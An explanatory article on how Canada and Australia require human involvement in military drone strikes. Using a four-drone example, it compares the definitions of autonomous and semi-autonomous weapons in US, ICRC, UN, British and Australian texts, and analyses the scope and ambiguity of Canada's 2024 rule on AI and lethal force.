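# Human-in-the-loop rules for military drones in Canada and Australia, and the line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

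## How a drone strike is decided and where people take part

Military drones, or uncrewed systems, are aircraft, vehicles and vessels with no one aboard. A remote operator, the drone's own software, or both may steer it. Some drones carry only cameras, while others carry missiles or bombs. One kind, the loitering munition, is itself the weapon and waits over an area before diving on a target with its warhead. As software takes over more of the work between launch and impact, governments have had to say which parts a person must keep. Canada's defence department says that applications of AI involving lethal force must always keep a "human in the loop", while Australia's defence department lists that arrangement only as one example of how people may keep control. Both positions depend on what people do in a strike, which usually involves several decisions by several people.

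### The targeting sequence

Air forces plan many strikes days ahead. The U.S. Air Force generally starts detailed planning 72 hours before the day of the mission and writes the targets into a daily order. Targets identified too late for the order go through a faster procedure called dynamic targeting. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* (November 2021) divides this procedure into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The *Air Force Doctrine Smart Book* (2026) still lists that edition as current.

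The wording "find, fix, track, target, engage, assess" goes back to October 1996, when General Ronald Fogleman, then head of the US Air Force, predicted that forces would become able to find, fix or track, and target anything moving on the Earth's surface. "Engage" and "assess" were added later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000). Officers call the full sequence the "kill chain". Canada's other allies work in much the same way. In a comment on the alliance's targeting doctrine (NATO, 2016), Italy describes a close variant, with an extra "exploit" step, as the common method for dynamic targeting.

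Suppose a radar picks up a vehicle moving behind enemy lines. In the find step, staff decide only whether it deserves a closer look, using priorities that commanders set beforehand. In the fix step, they turn more sensors on the vehicle to pinpoint its location and positively identify it. They establish whether it is friendly, hostile or neutral, then what type it is, and then, where possible, what its crew intends. They also estimate how long it will stay exposed. In the track step, they keep sensors on it. If they lose it, they return to the fix step, and sometimes to the find step.

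Most of the judgement happens in the target step, which can also take the longest. Staff choose the effect they want and a weapon to produce it. They estimate the harm to civilians nearby, check the strike against the law of war, the list of places nobody may strike and the rules of engagement (a force's orders on when it may fight), then get approval. In the engage step, someone confirms that the vehicle is hostile and sends the order to the operator of the chosen weapon. The assess step determines whether the strike worked and whether to try again.

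It is often unclear which person is "the human in the loop". On a planned mission, the commander approves the targets and the weapon's operator normally has the authority to engage them. For a target that emerges during the day, the U.S. Air Force wants whichever command post has the best information to hold that authority. The operator may also need clearance from someone else, such as a forward air controller or the crew of a radar aircraft, and certain sensitive targets need a decision from someone above the joint force commander. *For Canada, the march of the killer robots* (Reevely, 2026) quotes Leah West, a Carleton University professor and former Canadian Forces officer, who says of her own part in such decisions that the officer's initials go next to the order to strike and "you've got to feel confident".

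Drones can shorten the chain when the aircraft that detects a target can also attack it, as an armed remotely piloted aircraft can. The find and fix steps may then happen almost at once, and the target and engage steps may go ahead without a long round of coordination and approval. The same judgements are still needed, but fewer people make them and they have less time.

### Critical functions and the three loops

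A drone that follows waypoints or keeps its camera on a moving car does by itself something a pilot once did, but neither task determines what it hits. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, calls selecting and attacking targets the "critical functions" of a weapon, and its *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) reports on an expert meeting it held about them. In the six steps above, selection happens in the fix and target steps, and the attack is the engage step. Flying, navigating and sensing only support these functions. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) therefore does not count a weapon as autonomous merely because it navigates alone or locks on to a target defined beforehand, though official definitions differ on the details.

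*The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World*, an Australian Army Journal article, describes most systems now in the field as remotely piloted or autonomous only within narrow bounds, such as flying between waypoints, tracking a target or steering the weapon in the last stretch of flight (terminal guidance), with a person authorising attacks on people.

A weapon performs the critical functions itself when its sensors trigger the attack. After someone switches it on, its sensors measure things like heat, shape, sound or speed, and it strikes when the readings match a target profile, a generalised description of a kind of target. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons*, the user does not choose the specific target or the precise time or place of the strike. Such a weapon does not need AI. A landmine works the same way, and the ICRC counts mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. The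 ICRC also objects to the idea that such a machine "decides" anything, because a person decides to launch it and is accountable for what follows.

Three common phrases describe a person's place in all this, and one test separates them: what happens if the person does nothing?

A weapon with a human in the loop cannot attack until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks unless the person watching steps in. With a human out of the loop, the weapon attacks and nobody is in a position to stop it.

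The test also covers people who want to act but can't. If an enemy jams the radio link to a drone with a human in the loop, the drone does not strike. If the human is on the loop, the drone can still strike and the supervisor can't stop it, unless its designers made it stand down when it loses contact. The ICRC reports that, apart from mines, almost all autonomous weapons today have a human on the loop, meaning an operator who supervises in real time and can intervene. Guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship are a familiar example.

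The test does not measure whether an operator exercises judgement. An operator who approves every target within two seconds counts as in the loop, just as one who studies each target for an hour does. The faster operator may be accepting the machine's output without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias.

### One drone in four configurations

In each row below, an army sends the same small explosive drone against the same enemy military vehicle on a road. The rows differ only in how the work is divided between people and the drone.

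| Configuration | Who flies the drone | Who selects the vehicle | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered | A person, all the way to impact | The same person | No attack on the vehicle |
| Approval | Software | A person, by approving the attack | No attack |
| Homing | A person or software, then software alone on the final run | A person, before the final run | No attack before the person picks a vehicle; after that, the drone hits it |
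| Searching | Software | Software, by matching a target profile | The drone attacks whatever matches |

The steered drone and the approval drone both have a human in the loop, but their operators do different work. The steered drone's operator has to look for the vehicle and keep watching it. The approval drone's software may already have found a vehicle and marked it on a screen, and the operator then judges the software's suggestion.

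The homing drone is harder to classify. A person approved the attack on this particular vehicle, so a human was in the loop for target selection. During the final run, though, the drone will strike unless someone stops it. If an ambulance pulls up alongside, the operator can call the drone off only if they are still watching and the link still works. If the drone loses the vehicle behind a building and picks up a similar one on the other side, it will hit a vehicle nobody selected. Drones of roughly this kind are already used in war. West told Reevely that attack drones in Ukraine can switch into automated modes as they approach their targets.

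The user of the searching drone chooses an area, a length of time and a target profile, but not a particular vehicle. An operator is on the loop if they have live video and a way to abort, and out of the loop otherwise. The risk to civilians then depends heavily on how well the profile distinguishes military objects from civilian ones. According to the ICRC, for example, a weapon that reacts to the sonar signature and shape of a type of enemy submarine is less likely to strike a merchant ship by mistake, while a weapon meant for utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over carries a high risk of striking similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

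### What the law requires

The laws of war, or international humanitarian law, place three duties on the people who plan, order and carry out attacks. Distinction means attacking only combatants and military objectives. Attackers may not target civilians, except while those civilians are taking a direct part in the fighting, and they may not target soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precaution means doing everything feasible to check that the target is military, choosing weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and cancelling the attack if it becomes apparent that it would violate distinction or proportionality.

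These duties fall on the operators of all four drones, but at different moments. The person steering can keep judging until the last second, while the user of the searching drone must judge every strike it might make before switching it on. In the ICRC's view, that means anticipating whatever could trigger the drone, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active. Unlike a tank, a requisitioned civilian van is a military objective only while it carries soldiers, so its status may have changed by the time the drone arrives. The ICRC holds that sending the searching drone after troop carriers would be an indiscriminate attack, and so unlawful, if its user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it.

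The ICRC is campaigning for a new treaty on autonomous weapons and acknowledges that states disagree about what the existing rules require. One disagreement is over what counts as "an attack". The ICRC treats each strike by an autonomous weapon as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon, but others draw the boundaries differently. Canada and Australia are among the states that measure military advantage against an attack as a whole rather than isolated parts of it. That could matter for a drone that makes several strikes in one flight, although the ICRC would add strikes together only where they serve a common purpose, such as dismantling one air-defence system.

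A state must also review the weapon itself before using it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that binds both Canada and Australia, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether using it would break international law in some or all circumstances. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Inquiry into the Department of Defence Annual Report 2022–23* (2024) describes the Australian process, in which military lawyers ask whether the item is a weapon, how the forces would normally use it, what its technical details are and whether it complies with the legal principles. Article 36 does not specifically require a human in the loop. Reviewers might approve a searching drone for use against warships on the open sea but not for use in a town.

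The Australian Human Rights Commission calls the review a critical safeguard but notes that no mechanism enforces the duty to conduct it and that states need not disclose the results. It adds that software that keeps learning after the review can make the findings out of date. The ICRC holds that states must repeat the review whenever a change affects how a weapon selects or attacks targets.

### Why Canada and Australia face the question

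Canada and Australia are both buying armed uncrewed systems, and both fight beside the United States. Canada has ordered the MQ-9B, a large remotely piloted aircraft that can carry missiles, from the American company General Atomics. Australia is acquiring the Ghost Bat, an uncrewed jet meant to help protect its F-35 fighters, and it tests uncrewed vessels with Britain and the United States under their AUKUS security pact. The allies are experimenting with ways to work faster. *The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World* reports that AI cut targeting and coordination work from minutes to seconds in the US Army's Project Convergence trials. That leaves a Canadian or Australian officer in the same chain very little time to approve anything. Reevely expects Canada's position to become harder to hold as the United States develops weapons that can select their own targets.

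## How autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons are defined

Under most official definitions, the steered drone is not an autonomous weapon, but the other three drones are harder to classify. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs the US Congress, reports that international forums use no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. The definitions that governments and the ICRC do use can put the same drone in different categories. A rule about autonomous weapons applies only to weapons that meet its definition, so a few words can determine whether it covers a whole family of missiles.

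### The American definitions

The most detailed definitions are in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, which governs how American forces develop and use these weapons. It took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the defence secretary 90 days to issue an update. That deadline passed on 3 September, but the department does not appear to have published a new text, so the 2023 definitions still seem to apply.

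The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The words "once activated" mean that switching the weapon on does not count as further intervention. If it did, no weapon would qualify as autonomous, because somebody switches on every weapon. The Australian Human Rights Commission came close to counting activation as intervention in evidence to an Australian inquiry. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues*, the commission thought most lethal autonomous weapons were not "truly fully autonomous", since a person usually intervenes, "even if only to activate it".

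A semi-autonomous weapon system is one "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and steer the weapon to the target at the end. But the operator must decide what to attack. The directive defines target selection as identifying a target "for engagement", so a vehicle that software labels as a probable tank is not selected until a person decides to attack it. The legal scholar Aurel Sari (2026) points out that the directive also defines an operator as a person. A drone that took its targets straight from another computer, with nobody choosing among them, would therefore not be semi-autonomous.

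A clause on homing munitions broadens the semi-autonomous category. Some missiles lock on only after launch, when a sensor in the nose, called the seeker, switches on and scans for a target. The area the seeker covers at that moment is its "acquisition basket". The directive classes such a missile as semi-autonomous if its users rely on tactics and procedures to "maximize the probability" that the basket contains only targets an operator selected. Suppose an operator wants to hit a column of tanks ten kilometres away, works out where it will be when the missile arrives, and sets the seeker to switch on there. If a bus gets there first, the missile may lock on to the bus. The missile is still a semi-autonomous weapon, because the clause requires careful procedures but not certainty.

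The directive also names a sub-category, the operator-supervised autonomous weapon system. It must be designed so that operators can step in and end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", including when the weapon malfunctions. This is roughly a human on the loop, but the test is stricter, since a weapon whose supervisor could stop it only after the harm was done would not meet it. A supervised weapon still counts as autonomous, which people who take the word to mean "unsupervised" often miss.

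CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted, in discussing the 2012 directive, that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in American defence policy. The 2023 version does not use it either. Designers of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The label mainly determines who must approve the weapon. An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three again before the forces field it. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from that review, as are supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed ships and vehicles, or deployed drones against incoming objects. A programme office that wants to move quickly therefore has a reason to call its weapon semi-autonomous, although the department requires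 it to document why the exemption applies.

### The Red Cross, the United Nations and Britain

The ICRC's shorter definition says autonomous weapons "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". It has no semi-autonomous category. It also has none of the exclusions in the American Directive 3000.09, so it covers landmines, which the directive does not.

At the United Nations, the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) has worked on a definition under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts certain weapons. Its members call the definition a "characterization" and for years worked from a draft known as the rolling text. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, covers weapons integrated with other technology if the combined system can "identify, select, and engage a target" without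 anyone intervening. Sari quotes a version from the group's chair that refers more specifically to intervention by "a human operating the system".

The chair issued another rolling text in June 2026, and the characterization then became paragraph 25 of a draft final report. In a working paper for the group's last session, the ICRC (2026) called the paragraph "workable and principled" and urged states not to reduce its scope. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a final report from that session, which ended on 4 September. The paragraph has less legal force than the directive has inside the American forces, because the group was drafting elements of a possible instrument and had agreed that no part was settled until the whole text was.

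Britain's 2017 doctrine on unmanned aircraft used a much narrower definition, reserving "autonomous" for systems that understand higher-level intent and work out a course of action from it. It called machines that follow programmed rules "automated". Few if any existing weapons would have counted as autonomous under that definition. In 2023 a House of Lords committee on AI in weapons found that the government had no working definition of an autonomous weapon and urged it to adopt one.

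### Terms in use in Australia and Canada

Australian usage mixes several schemes. The Australian Army's *Robotic & Autonomous Systems Strategy* (2018) sorted machines into four levels, from remote operated through automatic and autonomic to autonomous. The army has since issued *Robotic & Autonomous Systems Strategy v2.0*, which draws on a concept for the whole defence force, but the research organisation RAND Australia still described the four levels to parliament as the army's framework.

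The levels fit the loop terms only in part:

- **Remote operated.** A person does the work from a distance. Nothing happens if the person does nothing, so this is a human in the loop.
- **Automatic.** By RAND's account a human remains in the loop here too. That is an odd use of the word, since in ordinary English an automatic weapon is one that keeps going by itself.
- **Autonomic.** A human "supervises or tasks" the machine. Supervising is being on the loop. A person who only assigns the task and walks away is out of it, yet the level covers both.
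- **Autonomous.** A human starts the process and the machine then acts independently, which matches a human out of the loop.

The Australian Army's last two levels conflict with the American terms. A gun that fires at incoming missiles while a sailor watches is autonomous under the American definition but only autonomic under the army's, as RAND describes it. RAND told parliament that the American, British and Chinese definitions resemble the army's but that each "differs to some legally significant degree".

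The Australian Defence Force's *Concept for Robotic and Autonomous Systems* (2021) uses a much broader label for the whole force. It applies "robotic and autonomous systems" to machines that are physically remote from their operator, that perform thinking-like functions for an operator, or both. A drone that a person steers all the way to its target therefore falls under the label. The label is suitable for a document about equipment in general, but it does not mean that a weapon is autonomous.

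Members of parliament have used the words loosely too. The committee that heard RAND understood autonomous weapons to "require a human to be 'in the loop' or 'on the loop'", and distinguished them from lethal autonomous weapons, which pick and attack targets independently. Under that usage, an autonomous weapon can be one that waits for approval. The later report on the 2023–24 Defence annual report, in the Parliament of Australia's *Uncrewed/Autonomous Systems and their integration into the Joint Force*, uses "uncrewed" for vehicles under full human control and describes autonomous systems as intelligent machines that "can operate without human intervention" by using AI to process information and make independent decisions. A footnote credits this description of autonomous systems to a 2019 ICRC paper on the technical side of human control, but the ICRC's definition of an autonomous *weapon*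 is much narrower because it is based on targeting.

Canada does not appear to have published an official definition of an autonomous weapon. Its human-in-the-loop rule can be applied without one to some extent, because it covers uses of AI that involve lethal force rather than a class of weapon. A definition would help with homing drones. Unlike the American homing clause, the phrase "human in the loop" does not by itself settle whether a Canadian officer's choice of a truck as the target is enough human involvement once the drone is on its final run.

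### The four drones under each definition

The table applies each definition to the four versions of the attack on the vehicle. The American row closely follows the directive's wording. The other rows apply general wording to the example, so a government lawyer might dispute some of the entries.

| Definition | Steered | Approval | Homing | Searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense, Directive 3000.09 | Outside the directive, as a manually guided munition | Semi-autonomous | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous; operator-supervised if someone can stop it in time |
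| ICRC | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous while it keeps to the chosen vehicle | Autonomous |
| United Nations draft, paragraph 25 | Not covered | Not covered | Open to argument if it can switch to another vehicle | Covered |
| British doctrine of 2017 | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous, only automated |
| Australian Army levels | Remote operated | Automatic | Automatic or autonomic | Autonomic if supervised, otherwise autonomous |
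| Parliament of Australia, 2023–24 report | Uncrewed | Autonomous | Autonomous on the final run | Autonomous |
| **Do the answers differ?** | No | Yes: the parliamentary report stands alone | Yes: three or more answers | Yes: Britain's 2017 doctrine stands alone, and the army's answer depends on supervision |

The definitions from the directive, the ICRC and the UN draft were written specifically for weapons, and they agree on three of the four drones. Much of the disagreement in the table comes from terms devised for other purposes, such as planning purchases or describing aircraft. The weapons definitions disagree only on the homing drone, for more than one reason.

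### Which function counts

The Australian parliamentary report defines autonomy by how a system operates in general, so an unarmed survey boat is autonomous if it navigates by itself. The approval drone is also autonomous under this definition, although it cannot attack anything until a person agrees. The definitions from the directive, the ICRC and the UN group are based only on the critical functions, not on how a weapon travels.

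Speakers often switch between the two senses. Air Vice-Marshal Nicholas Hogan told the committee that Australia's Ghost Bat jet could move autonomously and that the air force would call it "semi-autonomous" because a person always has control of it. He was talking about flying the aircraft, whereas the directive uses the word to describe who chooses the target.

Even people who count only the critical functions disagree about which functions belong on the list. In September 2025, the UN chair's draft covered weapons that can "select and engage" a target. Whether to add "identify" became one of the most debated issues of the week, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. A weapon has to perform every function on the list to be covered, so each added verb creates another ground for arguing that a weapon is not covered.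 The maker of the searching drone, for example, might say that the user identified the target by writing the target profile, and that the drone only matched it.

The chair nevertheless restored "identify". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* reports that he added a sub-paragraph to address the concern about narrowing the scope. He later explained that, under this sub-paragraph, a weapon is still covered if people give it a class of targets and it selects which objects to hit. The searching drone would therefore be covered, despite its maker's argument.

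CSIS wants to widen the definition in another direction, to include targeting software. *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides what to strike and when is itself a weapon system, even if it runs only at headquarters. The approval drone lends this argument some support. The software that put a box around the vehicle may have affected the outcome more than anything in the airframe, yet the directive calls the weapon semi-autonomous however heavily the operator relies on that box. But a definition broad enough to cover all targeting software could also cover a program that sorts photographs for an analyst, unless it specifies how close to the decision the software has to be.

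### One object or a class of objects

A person can select a target by pointing at it or by describing it. The directive allows pointing at a "specific target group", which is a discrete set of potential targets, such as one flight of aircraft, one formation of tanks or one flotilla of ships. A class or type of target is too general to qualify, and the directive gives "a particular model of tank" as an example.

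If an operator chooses a column of eight tanks and lets the missile decide which of the eight to hit, the weapon is semi-autonomous. The same missile is autonomous if the operator tells it to hit any tank of that model, because the machine is then selecting the target, though it may hit the same tank in both cases.

The UN group has moved to nearly the same position. In a United Nations transcript, the chair explains that a "specific group of targets" means a grouping that the people who plan, decide on or carry out the attack "have themselves determined", such as a particular formation they have identified. If they set only a category and the system picks objects within it, the system still falls under the definition. Another United Nations transcript records Nigeria's support for adding the word "specific". Without that word, "all military trucks in the district" could count as a group.

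A group can change after an operator selects it, however. An operator who selects a convoy of five trucks at noon may not know that a civilian lorry joined it at ten past. Neither the directive's definition nor the chair's explanation specifies how long a selection lasts, or whether a vehicle that joins the convoy becomes part of the target. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in the American law and security journal Just Security, supports keeping the directive's basic categories but suggests they may be too broad for different kinds of target groups.

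### Capability or intended use

The two main American definitions class a weapon as autonomous if it *can* select targets, and as semi-autonomous if its makers and users *intend* it to attack only what an operator selected. A missile that locks on after launch can fit both definitions, because its seeker can pick out a tank that nobody chose, but its users intend it to find the tank they did choose. The homing clause classes such a missile as semi-autonomous.

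Intended use also decides whether the three officials have to review a weapon. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt if the forces do not intend it to act autonomously in any mode. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes must be reviewed unless another exemption applies. Commanders may not use or modify an exempt weapon outside those limits without fresh approval. This restriction can be strict in practice, but it relies on orders and paperwork. The definition does not require the manufacturer to make the weapon physically incapable of choosing a target.

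The UN chair, however, explained at the September session that paragraph 25 covers "any system with the mentioned capability", whatever its designers intended. Nigeria backed the paragraph partly because it is based on what a system can do.

There is a good case for the capability test, because an outsider can examine a weapon, or at least its software, but not an intention. Intentions also change. An army that bought homing drones to strike chosen vehicles may start launching them at empty roads in the hope of finding a vehicle there. If only an update or a setting separates the two uses, a definition based on intention lets the weapon change category overnight with no visible sign.

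However, a strict capability test could cover many older missiles that armed forces have long used under close control, because many seekers can lock on to the wrong thing. States that own such missiles would have a reason to reject the definition or weaken it with exceptions. The test would also treat a missile fired at a lone warship on open sea much like one fired into traffic. The exclusion for a specific group that people have chosen partly addresses this, but it is unclear whether it covers the homing drone that can lose its vehicle behind a building and attack another. The chair's reasoning seems to give more weight to the drone's ability to attack a truck that nobody chose than to the user's choice of a particular truck.

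### Whether there is a line to draw

Machines take over human work gradually. RAND described the army's levels of autonomy as points within a "spectrum", and the air force has its own five-level scale. If autonomy is a matter of degree, the border between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is artificial, like the border between warm and hot.

The army's experience gives this objection some support. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education website, describes the automatic, autonomic and autonomous levels as "difficult to specify clearly". It suggests that the strategy may have gone into too much detail about how a machine achieves its autonomy. The article still offers a definition, but replaces the levels with a yes-or-no test for armed uncrewed vehicles: whether the vehicle can use its weapon "without a human directly approving each engagement".

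The scale of autonomy measures how much a machine can do without help, but the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends on whether a person or the machine picks the target. An advanced aircraft that crosses a continent alone, avoids radar and waits for human approval before attacking is far along the scale but still semi-autonomous. A landmine can do almost nothing, yet the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considers it autonomous. Adding more levels to the scale would not make either case clearer.

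This answer works less well because selection is a matter of degree. An operator might select one truck, a convoy of five, every truck on a stretch of road for the next ten minutes, or every truck in a district until nightfall. Somewhere between the convoy and the stretch of road, the operator is no longer choosing particular trucks but describing which trucks to attack. The directive and the UN draft both try to draw the line there, with the convoy clearly on one side and the district on the other. The stretch of road is harder to classify. If the operator has watched the road and knows that only the convoy is on it, the order is nearly a selection of the convoy. Otherwise, the operator doesn't know which trucks will turn up.

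Lawyers often work with definitions that, like this one, have no sharp boundary. Soldiers already have to judge whether an attack is proportionate, for example, and that rule has no exact threshold. A definition can still be useful if it leaves few doubtful cases and someone is responsible for deciding them. This definition is weaker because its doubtful cases include homing missiles and drones that switch to automatic guidance near the target, which are common weapons.

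Designers can reduce the number of cases in which the capability test and the intended-use test disagree. Directive 3000.09 requires that a weapon unable to complete an attack as its operator intended either end the attack or get "additional operator input before continuing". If a homing drone built to that standard lost sight of its chosen truck behind a building, it would break off the attack, or show its operator the next truck and wait. If it does so reliably, it can attack only a truck its operator has chosen, and both tests classify it the same way.

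## What Canada's defence policy requires

Canada's rule on AI and lethal force is one sentence in a strategy its defence department published in March 2024. A looser promise from 2017 applies to all lethal force, with or without AI. Neither text specifies what the person involved has to do, or when. This omission matters a great deal for a drone that finishes an attack by itself, though hardly at all for one that someone steers all the way to its target.

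### The 2017 promise

In June 2017, Justin Trudeau's government released a defence policy, "Strong, Secure, Engaged", that opened the way for Canada to own armed drones. The Simons Foundation's *Canada, the Arctic, and the expanding world of drones* quotes its plan for an armed, remotely piloted aircraft "capable of conducting surveillance and precision strikes". On the same page of the policy, the government promised that the forces would maintain "appropriate human involvement" in the use of "military capabilities that can exert lethal force".

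The government left the details for later. The Department of National Defence's *Strong, Secure, Engaged* (2017), a speech presenting the policy, includes a pledge to promote international norms for the "appropriate, responsible, and lawful use" of such systems. According to CBC News' *Feds considering armed drones for military use* (2017), Trudeau said "fulsome discussions" would accompany any decision to use them in new or different ways.

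Canada's promise of "appropriate" human involvement is broad, covering a rifle or a frigate's gun as well as a drone. It is also weak, because "appropriate" does not specify how much involvement is needed. The American directive uses similar wording, "appropriate levels of human judgment", and permits autonomous weapons once senior officials approve them, so Canada's wording does not obviously forbid them.

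Project Ploughshares, a Canadian disarmament research group, objected in *More clarity on Canada's views on military applications of artificial intelligence needed* that the policy neither defined appropriate human involvement nor explained how to determine it. The policy also did not rule out cases in which the appropriate amount was none.

Ploughshares found a stricter but informal line in the navy. Rear Admiral Casper Donovan, who was responsible for planning future ships, had told the Financial Post that "we're not pursuing any AI that is connected to employing weapon systems". He called this a red line, but said the navy had never explicitly told itself it had one. Ploughshares asked whether the line was official policy and whether every commander understood it the same way.

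In December 2019 Canada's foreign minister was instructed to work towards an international ban on "fully autonomous weapons systems", according to Project Ploughshares' *Canada to support a ban on autonomous weapons*. This was a diplomatic task and set no rule for Canadian forces. Khursheed (2023), in *Canada Needs to Develop Policy on the Use of AI-Based Weapons*, wrote that the country still lacked a policy on developing and using military AI.

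### What the 2024 sentence covers

The Department of National Defence (2024) and the Canadian Armed Forces partly filled that gap with a joint AI strategy, which aims to make both organisations "AI-enabled" by 2030. General Wayne Eyre, then the country's top military officer, and Bill Matthews, then the department's top civil servant, signed the foreword.

The sentence about lethal force belongs to one of six principles, which the Department of National Defence also published separately as its *Guiding Principles*. Under this principle, AI should add to human action and decision-making without replacing it, and the amount of human involvement should depend on each system's risk and impact. Human involvement may be minimal for low-risk uses, but "applications involving lethal force must always retain the human in the loop".

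A comparison of human and machine intelligence elsewhere in the strategy suggests why. The weaknesses it lists for AI include being unable to understand the implications of decisions or judge how important a problem is. The human weaknesses include fatigue and trouble staying accurate during monotonous work. Approving targets on a screen all night is monotonous, so the comparison also gives a reason to doubt that having a person present is enough.

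The sentence has less legal force than "must always" suggests. It is a guiding principle in a strategy, not a law or an order. Parliament did not vote on it, and a later chief of the defence staff and deputy minister could replace it. "Must" is also the strategy's usual verb for its aims, as in the same list's principle that the department must overcome institutional scepticism about AI. "Always" makes the sentence about lethal force stricter than most of the others, because it leaves no exception for emergencies or purely defensive weapons.

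The rule's scope depends on what counts as AI. The department defines AI as a computer's ability to do things "normally associated with human cognition", such as reasoning and learning. It adds that experts no longer regard many older technologies as AI. A landmine is plainly outside the rule. A ship's gun that follows fixed instructions may be outside it too, and so might a drone that searches for and dives on anything above a certain temperature. Only the 2017 promise would clearly cover those weapons. The American and Red Cross definitions avoid this problem because they are based on what a weapon does, whatever technology it uses.

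The Canadian rule is also wider than those definitions because it covers "applications", which can include software used only at headquarters. If a program ranks possible targets and an officer then sends a crewed jet to bomb one of them, the program is arguably an application involving lethal force. CSIS proposed widening the American definition to cover such software, and the Canadian wording already seems to cover it. It is unclear whether the rule also applies to software used much earlier, such as a program that sorts satellite photographs and may supply the first clue for a strike weeks later.

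Under the strategy, the forces are expected to use AI in targeting, with tools that help people "monitor, predict, target" and respond to an adversary faster. Donovan's informal limit would have kept AI out of any use of weapons. The 2024 sentence therefore permits a use of AI that at least one senior officer had thought off limits, provided a person stays involved.

### What the person has to do

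The strategy does not define "human in the loop". Even if the term has its usual meaning, that a person must approve the attack, that approval can be narrow or broad. The table applies three possible readings to the drones from the earlier example, and the steered drone meets the requirement under all three.

| What the person must do | Approval drone | Homing drone | Searching drone |
|---|---|---|---|
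| Confirm the attack until shortly before impact | Complies if the operator can still call it off | Complies only if the operator keeps watching and the link holds | Does not comply |
| Choose the particular target, after which software may finish the attack | Complies | Complies while it keeps to the chosen vehicle | Does not comply |
| Switch the weapon on, having set an area and a type of target | Complies | Complies | Complies |

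The last reading would make the rule almost useless, since every weapon would satisfy it. It is also hard to reconcile with the principle that AI should not replace human decisions, because the searching drone's software would be choosing which vehicle to hit. Reevely interprets the policy as banning any machine that can decide for itself what to kill, which would rule out that reading.

Choosing between the middle and strictest readings is harder. The middle reading resembles the American treatment of homing weapons and would let Canada keep using missiles that guide themselves after launch. The strictest reading gives civilians more protection in the last seconds of an attack, but it could prohibit a drone that loses its link during the final run, even when a person chose the target properly. The middle reading seems more likely because the strictest would raise doubts about whether many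 ordinary missiles are allowed, but the published texts do not confirm it.

An officer's knowledge matters as well as the timing of the approval. Immediately after the sentence on lethal force, the strategy says that decisions and outcomes should be explainable "where possible". An officer could therefore approve a strike on a vehicle without learning why software had marked it as hostile. A later passage is stricter. When AI assists human judgement, the Department of National Defence wants staff to justify and document the choice to use it, with mechanisms to ensure that "the ultimate decisions are traceable and explainable". A log of who approved the strike would make the officer's decision traceable, but it would not explain why the software marked the vehicle as hostile.

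### Later policies and statements

Canada updated its overall defence policy in April 2024, a month after the AI strategy. In the Department of National Defence's *Our North, Strong and Free* (2024), the government promises to "explore options" for buying surveillance and strike drones. It makes a firmer commitment on long-range missiles for the Army, which it says it will acquire. The funding tables include about C$2.7 billion over 20 years for those missiles and have no separate line for strike drones.

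The 2024 defence policy predicts that AI will speed up decisions, improve target recognition and control "a range of autonomous systems", but it does not appear to repeat either the 2017 promise or the human-in-the-loop sentence. This omission does not withdraw them, since the policy describes itself as continuing "Strong, Secure, Engaged", and the AI strategy lists that 2017 document among the policies it aligns with. However, Canada's firmest statement about lethal AI remains in the AI strategy, which is about adopting technology, while the defence policy, which sets out which weapons to buy, has no matching condition. The government plans to review its defence policy every four years, so the next opportunity to add one should come around 2028.

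At an international summit on military AI in September 2024, the defence minister used different words again, promising that humans will "always remain at the forefront of significant decisions" (Department of National Defence, *Minister of National Defence Remarks at the Responsible AI in the Military*, 2024). This could cover more than lethal force, since closing a port or cutting off a city's power is also a significant decision. But being at the forefront of a decision is vaguer than having to approve an attack, and a commander who sets the plan and leaves the strikes to software might claim to be at the forefront. A summit speech doesn't amend the strategy, so the strategy's stricter wording still applies.

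The department restated the rule in March 2026, when Reevely asked about it. Its spokesperson, Kened Sadiku, said that human involvement brings safeguards such as "the opportunity to challenge biased data and hold a decision-maker accountable".

Those two benefits require different things of the person. To challenge biased data, a person needs to see the data, know how the software tends to go wrong, and have time to object. Accountability requires much less, perhaps only a record of who approved the order, so an officer who approves every suggestion in two seconds is still accountable despite challenging nothing.

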